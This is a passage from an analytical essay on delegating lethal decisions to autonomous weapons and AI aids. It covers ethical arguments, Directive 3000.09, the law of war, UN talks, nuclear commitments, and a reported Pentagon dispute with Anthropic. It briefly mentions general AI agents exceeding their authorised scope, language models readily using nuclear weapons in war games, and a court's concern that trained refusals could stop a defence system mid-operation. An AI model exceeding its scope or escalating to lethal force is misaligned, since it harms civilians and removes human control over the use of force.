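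Sparrow objects that this treats ethics as a list of clear rules with a clear order of priority. Whether an attack would cause disproportionate civilian harm depends on what the attack would achieve, what else could achieve it and what would happen if nobody attacked. The governor also needs to perceive the situation correctly. A warship with a hole below the waterline may be no threat because it needs its whole crew to stay afloat, but it may look the same on radar as one that is ready to fight.

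Sparrow also rejects having the machine refer a decision to a person whenever it is unsure. He argues that recognising a hard ethical question takes as much understanding as answering it. This is too strong, because some warning signs require no ethical understanding, such as a missing transponder reply or a position outside the area where the navy tested the system. Soar's impasses are another useful signal. But Sparrow's objection holds when the rules produce one confident, wrong answer, because nothing then triggers a referral.

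Sparrow is more favourable to limits on where a weapon operates and what it attacks. Submarine warfare involves few civilians, and tanks and aircraft have distinctive shapes and radar signatures. A commander could confine the weapon to a defined area, or "kill box", in which destroying any military object would be justified. Such limits are much easier to test than a machine's ability to judge proportionality. Sparrow is too optimistic about aircraft, though, as the Vincennes and Patriot incidents show. A kill box in the air would have to exclude civil and friendly flights, not just rely on the weapon to recognise them.

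Johnson and colleagues also warn that future systems may keep learning while in use. The system on patrol would then differ from the version that passed the tests. This is another reason to switch off a Soar program's chunking and reinforcement learning before a patrol and to test any new rules ashore.

General AI agents, which plan their own steps and can use many software tools, are harder to confine. The basic requirement for delegating a task to an agent is that it stays within its authorised scope, so one that sometimes exceeded that scope would be unsuitable even if it identified aircraft extremely well.

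A Soar program can send only the commands its designers have connected to it, whereas a general agent may combine its tools in ways nobody listed. Soar's behaviour is easier to limit partly because it can do much less, which is also a disadvantage. Before delegating to a general agent, a navy would need positive evidence that the agent stays within its limits, even while an enemy is trying to deceive it.

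### Approval at machine speed

Asaro requires more than a person's involvement in the decision. The person must have time to deliberate, suitable training and enough information, and must be accountable for the decision. He writes that someone who has to confirm a stream of targets by pressing a button "may be no better than an automaton". He adds that our ability to degrade human decisions to this level is no reason to lower the standard.

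According to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, U.S. forces used AI in operations against Iran to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That is an average of one target every 2.9 minutes. This average is not a measure of how long anyone spent on each target, because many people may have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets long before.

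It does allow a rough calculation of the staff that careful review would take:

```
ILLUSTRATIVE EXAMPLE: reviewing 2,000 targets in 96 hours

Two hours per target:          2,000 × 2 = 4,000 hours
One reviewer, 12-hour shifts:  4 × 12    = 48 hours
Reviewers needed:              4,000 / 48 = 84
```

A large military could find 84 trained reviewers, although that is a lot. Hurried approval of planned strikes is therefore largely a choice about staffing and pace. But extra reviewers would not help in missile defence, because the missile arrives in 30 seconds.

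Supporters of delegation can fairly argue that an officer's nominal approval is worse than none, because it encourages the navy to treat the machine as a mere aid and test it less strictly, and leaves the officer to take the blame. Sparrow raised a version of this problem in 2007. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon an AI has marked as an enemy makes the final decision, but if the AI was wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible.

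When people have no time to make a real decision about each shot, they can still choose the area, the kinds of target and the hours of operation, and they can switch the system off. People disagree about whether this is enough. Asaro wants a person to decide on every use of lethal force, while someone who accepts Arkin's reasoning would ask whether the arrangement kills fewer innocent people.

### Who can answer for the result

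In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military can already assign responsibility for what autonomous weapons do through its chain of command. On a warship, the designers might be responsible for a rule that confuses two tracks, the testers for approving it, and the captain for switching the system on near a civil air route. A senior commander could also accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does.

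Sparrow would say that this punishes people for events outside their control. But a commander who knows the error rate and can refuse the weapon controls whether anyone faces the risk, and societies routinely hold people responsible for accepting risks. A bigger weakness is that when many people share responsibility for a death, it can happen that nobody answers for it. The British inquiry into the Tornado shooting found faults in the classification criteria, the training and the communications, and many people had contributed to those faults. Organisations had this problem before anyone built autonomous weapons, though software increases the number of people who share responsibility.

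*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument outright and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Sparrow himself narrows the argument in *Robots and Respect*. He suspects that it depends on a demanding idea of autonomy, and accepts that some of the weapons then in development would have no agency and would simply carry out their users' intentions. A Soar program with hand-written rules and its learning switched off belongs in this group. The responsibility argument has much more force against a general agent that works out its own plan.

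A navy can apply the argument as a practical test. Before it deploys a system, it should name the person who will answer for each kind of failure and give that person the power to stop the deployment. If nobody who fully understands the system is willing to accept that responsibility, the navy has a good reason to keep the decision with the crew.

### Does a faster enemy force the issue?

Sparrow expects military competition to weaken any promise of human oversight. Battles are getting faster, and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its human operator. Once one country has weapons that do not need approval, others will have a strong incentive to copy it. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically, but he offered no evidence in the article. Such a weapon would be fast and easy to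 build, but like a landmine, it would not distinguish between targets.

An enemy's speed matters more in some tasks than in others. Some missiles are so fast that defence against them has to be automatic, but when choosing targets on land, a faster machine can give people more time. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led U.S. Central Command, recalled that his forces left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. AI can help analyse such information without deciding what to attack.

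Two fast systems can also provoke each other. Asaro compares this with the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones average. Share prices can recover, but a missile strike can't be reversed. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* likewise lists failures that cascade at machine speed among the military objections to these weapons. So although an enemy's speed is a good reason for fast defence, it is a poor reason for fast retaliation.

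Jamming is a harder problem. If a drone returns home whenever it loses its link, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. An unmanned submarine cannot stay in regular contact without risking detection. Supporters of a fixed limit should admit that their side would lose some battles because of it. They can try to reduce the disadvantage by getting other countries to accept the same limit, though each would need a way to check that the others had kept it.

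### What a human-like design adds

A program modelled on an expert's thinking may seem better suited to delegated decisions than other software, and its readable rules do help with audit. After a mistaken report, an investigator can find the rule that proposed it, the facts that matched that rule and the prohibition that should have blocked the report. A reviewer can also check one prohibition without understanding the whole program, because no numeric preference can outweigh it. The reviewer only has to find every Soar operator that can send a command to the weapon and confirm that the prohibition covers each one in all relevant conditions.

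Predicting everything that a large program will do is much harder. TacAir-Soar had over 4,500 rules in 1997:

```
Pairs of rules:       4,500 × 4,499 / 2 = 10,122,750
At one pair a second: about 117 days without a break
```

Most of these pairs never affect each other, and software can find many of those that do. But some faults involve three or more rules, and others appear only when events happen in a particular order. In the earlier air traffic control example, two readable rules combined to make Soar radio an aircraft when the officer wanted to ask the controllers first. OpCog's team of aircraft posed a similar problem. Readable rules help more with explaining a failure than with ruling one out, so a rule-based program needs as much scenario testing as any other.

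A program's resemblance to an expert is a weaker reason to delegate decisions to it. In the AMBR project, models that fitted people's learning well made much worse predictions when the requests changed. A program can match an experienced officer on every recorded contact and still do something absurd with the next one, because it lacks the common sense that the officer has but nobody wrote down.

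Even a program that perfectly copied a captain's thinking would have no authority to order an attack. A captain has that authority because a state has appointed her, can relieve her of command and can put her on trial. A junior officer who learned to decide exactly as she does would not gain it either.

### An incoming missile

The case for letting a machine decide to fire is strongest when a missile is about to hit a ship. Nobody is aboard the missile, so shooting it down affronts no one's dignity, and the crew may die if the system waits for approval. Sparrow calls the Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships at close range, automatic. He reserves "autonomous" for weapons complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what they will attack even when they work perfectly.

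People still have to make the important judgements beforehand, when they define what counts as a missile and decide when to switch the system on. The Patriot system's definition was broad enough to include a Tornado jet. A safer rule would let the ship fire automatically only at objects that no crewed aircraft could resemble, such as one flying a few metres above the sea at 900 metres per second. The slower missile in the earlier example is easier to confuse with an aircraft, but it leaves an officer 90 seconds, which may be enough to stop a mistaken shot.

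### An ambiguous aircraft

An unidentified aircraft probably has people aboard, and a ship's crew usually has minutes to decide whether to fire, so Arkin's argument about stress deserves some weight. A machine that compared the Vincennes crew's reports with the ship's own data could have flagged the mistaken ones at once. That would have given the crew some of the kind of "forceful backup" that the Navy found lacking on the Gettysburg.

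The machine can collect the evidence, estimate the probability that an aircraft is attacking, and issue a warning when an officer's account contradicts the data. It could also block a missile launch until the captain deliberately overrides the warning, provided the override is quick enough for self-defence. The captain should keep the decision to fire, because it requires weighing the harm of killing passengers against the harm of letting an attacker through.

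Better machines could make this division harder to defend. Suppose a system misidentified far fewer aircraft than experienced crews did, even when pilots were lost or transponders were broken. Leaving the decision to the captain would then mean more innocent deaths, and those who agree with Asaro would have to say that the principle justifies them. No published comparison yet comes close to showing such an advantage, and the results from Zhao's Soar program certainly do not.

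### Whether to begin an attack

Suppose an enemy missile battery on the coast has tracked a ship for an hour without firing, and commanders are considering whether to destroy it. A machine can help locate the battery, estimate how many civilians are nearby and compare the available weapons. It can also try to predict the enemy's response, though data about how this enemy behaves in a crisis will be scarce.

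Commanders still have to decide what they want to achieve, how much risk to civilians it would justify and whether they are prepared to start a wider war. Greater accuracy would not give a machine the right to decide these questions for them. Arkin's article gives little support for letting a machine decide whether to start a wider war, since it deals mainly with conduct during a war and largely sets aside the decision to fight one. Language models readily used nuclear weapons in Payne's games, which is a further, if limited, reason for caution.

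The argument from speed is also weak here because the commanders have had an hour. They may fear that the battery will fire first, but the ship can automate its defence against missiles without automating the attack on the battery. Reliable defences make it easier to leave the attack to human judgement, since a crew that expects to survive the first missile has less reason to strike before it is sure.

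## What current rules require of human decision-makers

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A captain deciding whether to let her ship fire at an aircraft must follow the general law of war, her country's standing orders and the rules of engagement for the mission. The best-known standing order on autonomy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that neither version explains "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the United States called the term flexible and said people can exercise judgement by deciding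 how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. On this reading, a captain who checks the air traffic and then switches on automatic missile defence may have exercised enough judgement, although nobody approves the individual shots.

Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the aircraft identification experiments who was then a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

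Its categories depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous one attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that a human operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific group, but "all aircraft of this model" is not. Applied to some invented cases, the categories work out like this:

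| System | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires by itself at incoming missiles while an officer watches and can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Exempt |
| A missile homes in on an aircraft that an officer chose | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| A drone searches an area and attacks any radar of a given model | Autonomous | Required twice |
| Part of a weapon system ranks aircraft, and an officer selects one | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
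| Separate planning software recommends targets | Probably not a weapon system | Outside the directive |

Three senior officials carry out the review before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask a human operator if it cannot. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review, but the law of war still applies.

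The exemption for the ship's gun covers supervised defence of crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapon targets equipment and not people. The exemption is reasonable for fast missiles, but the Patriot shootings also happened in missile defence, so a familiar defensive role does not make a system safe. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review.

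An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the approval no longer covers them. A Soar program that kept learning on patrol could gradually reach that point by adding small rules.

The directive binds only the Pentagon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

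The directive may also change soon. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that this text has no specific testing protocols for AI. It does require developers to test that the AI is robust and that they can quickly reprogram it, but it sets no pass mark.

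US allies use similarly open-ended phrases. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the British standard is "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

### The duties at the point of attack

The law of war imposes three main duties on anyone who attacks: to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The fullest treaty wording is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties as customary law.

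For the captain, *distinction* means establishing whether the aircraft is military. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify the target, such as calling it by radio when there is time. She must also cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

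Lawyers disagree about whether people can meet these duties by programming a weapon in advance. The United States has argued at the UN that the law binds people and does not require a weapon to make legal judgements. On this view, a commander decides to attack when she activates the weapon, and her decision is lawful if it is reasonable given what she knows then. Supporters can point to the cruise missile, which also strikes some time after the last human decision.

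The missile's target, however, is fixed at launch. According to Anews, the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. The user must then weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing these details, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that this makes the law hard to follow.

How much the objection matters depends partly on how long the weapon stays active. Suppose an airliner strays into the area once every ten hours on average, at random times:

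```
ILLUSTRATIVE EXAMPLE: chance that an airliner enters the area

Weapon active for 30 minutes:  1 − e^(−0.5/10) =  5%
Weapon active for 12 hours:    1 − e^(−12/10)  = 70%
```

A captain who checks the area and activates the weapon for half an hour has a fairly good basis for her judgement. After 12 hours, her check is very weak evidence of who is there, and the duty to cancel helps only if somebody is still watching. A programmer can add conditions that make the weapon stop, such as a civil transponder reply, but cannot list every fact that would change the captain's mind. Advance programming is therefore easiest to defend for short periods and in small areas.

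### The talks in Geneva

Governments are discussing new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

In 2019, governments adopted guiding principles, one of which states that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". The principles are a political commitment and create no new legal duties. On 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the convention's group of governmental experts adopted its final report by consensus. The report contains "elements for an instrument" but leaves the instrument's legal form open. These elements give negotiators a starting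 point but do not bind military commanders. A 2025 working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", though the experts may have changed the wording since.

In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked the convention's review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November without granting one. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts instead have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

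The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, its 2021 position proposes limits on the types of target, on where, how long and on what scale the weapon operates, and on its use where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Automatic defence against missiles could continue under these proposals. A weapon that attacked crewed fighters on its own would be a harder case, because a fighter is a military object but the weapon might mistake an airliner for one.

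According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough, and its procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. The United States has preferred non-binding measures, partly because it expects autonomy to make attacks more precise, although precision does not help when the weapon has misidentified its target.

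In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations, but such resolutions are not binding either. Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russia's consent, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties.

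### Nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

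The American wording is broader, because "informing" can cover the people who check an attack warning before it reaches the president. The statement with China covers only the decision itself, so a president who relied on a false warning from a machine would still satisfy it. None of these statements is a treaty, so a later government can abandon them without breaking one.

Congress made a related commitment in the defence act for 2025, which states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The provision is law, but Congress worded it as a statement of policy and attached no penalty.

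The Biden administration had also barred national security agencies from using AI to remove the human from these actions, in guidance issued with National Security Memorandum 25. Trump's June memorandum rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance". Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex may mention them. The rescission does not affect the statement in the defence act.

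### A supplier that set its own limits

Anthropic developed a version of its Claude language models for national security work but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk, which barred its models from Pentagon systems and contractors' defence work.

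Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic under a statute that mainly concerns adversaries who might sabotage government systems. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that the government wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model.

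On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a broader law, which covers anyone able to disrupt the technology. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority and the dissent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through the model's training, and that these restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users. In his view, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Anthropic says it is considering further review.

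The majority's worry is serious for a ship's crew, who cannot have an aid that refuses to work during an attack. But a navy that knows in advance about a written ban on one use can buy something else for that job, whereas it may discover a trained refusal only when the model stops. The rulings, as reported, concern whether the government could exclude the company, and do not settle whether Claude can safely choose targets.

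Beyond this one dispute, the June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which their missions depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit government use. If agencies apply it that way, limits on autonomous weapons will depend almost entirely on the government's own rules.

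### Aids that only recommend

Those rules are weakest for decision aids. Suppose a navy uses a program that ranks aircraft by threat and shows the officer only the top five. If the program is part of a weapon system, the directive treats it as semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review, because the officer still selects the target. If it is separate software, the directive probably doesn't apply at all. Yet the ranking determines which aircraft the officer considers, and people often fail to notice what an aid leaves out.

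A treaty on autonomous weapons might also fail to require that advisory software be checked before anyone relies on it. Prompt Media distinguishes such weapons from Israel's Lavender and a similar system, The Gospel, because the two systems do not carry out attacks themselves. The law of war still binds whoever acts on their advice.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how loosely some teams follow the Pentagon's guidelines for AI in general. For a report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously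 monitor the project in use. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which the review's director said is not a department instruction. The office that helps teams apply the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. But the survey shows that a targeting tool can get well into development before anyone has decided who will monitor it afterwards.

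NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a person initiates them. The chapter also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the chapter, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. Under such systems, an officer would monitor attacks started by AI and would have to intervene to stop one.

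*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close much of the gap, but it could overwhelm the reviewers. Two reviews for each of 300 projects would require a few of the Pentagon's most senior officials to make 600 decisions, even though many of the projects don't involve targets. A narrower rule could require independent review only for aids that recommend an attack or determine which possible targets a person sees.
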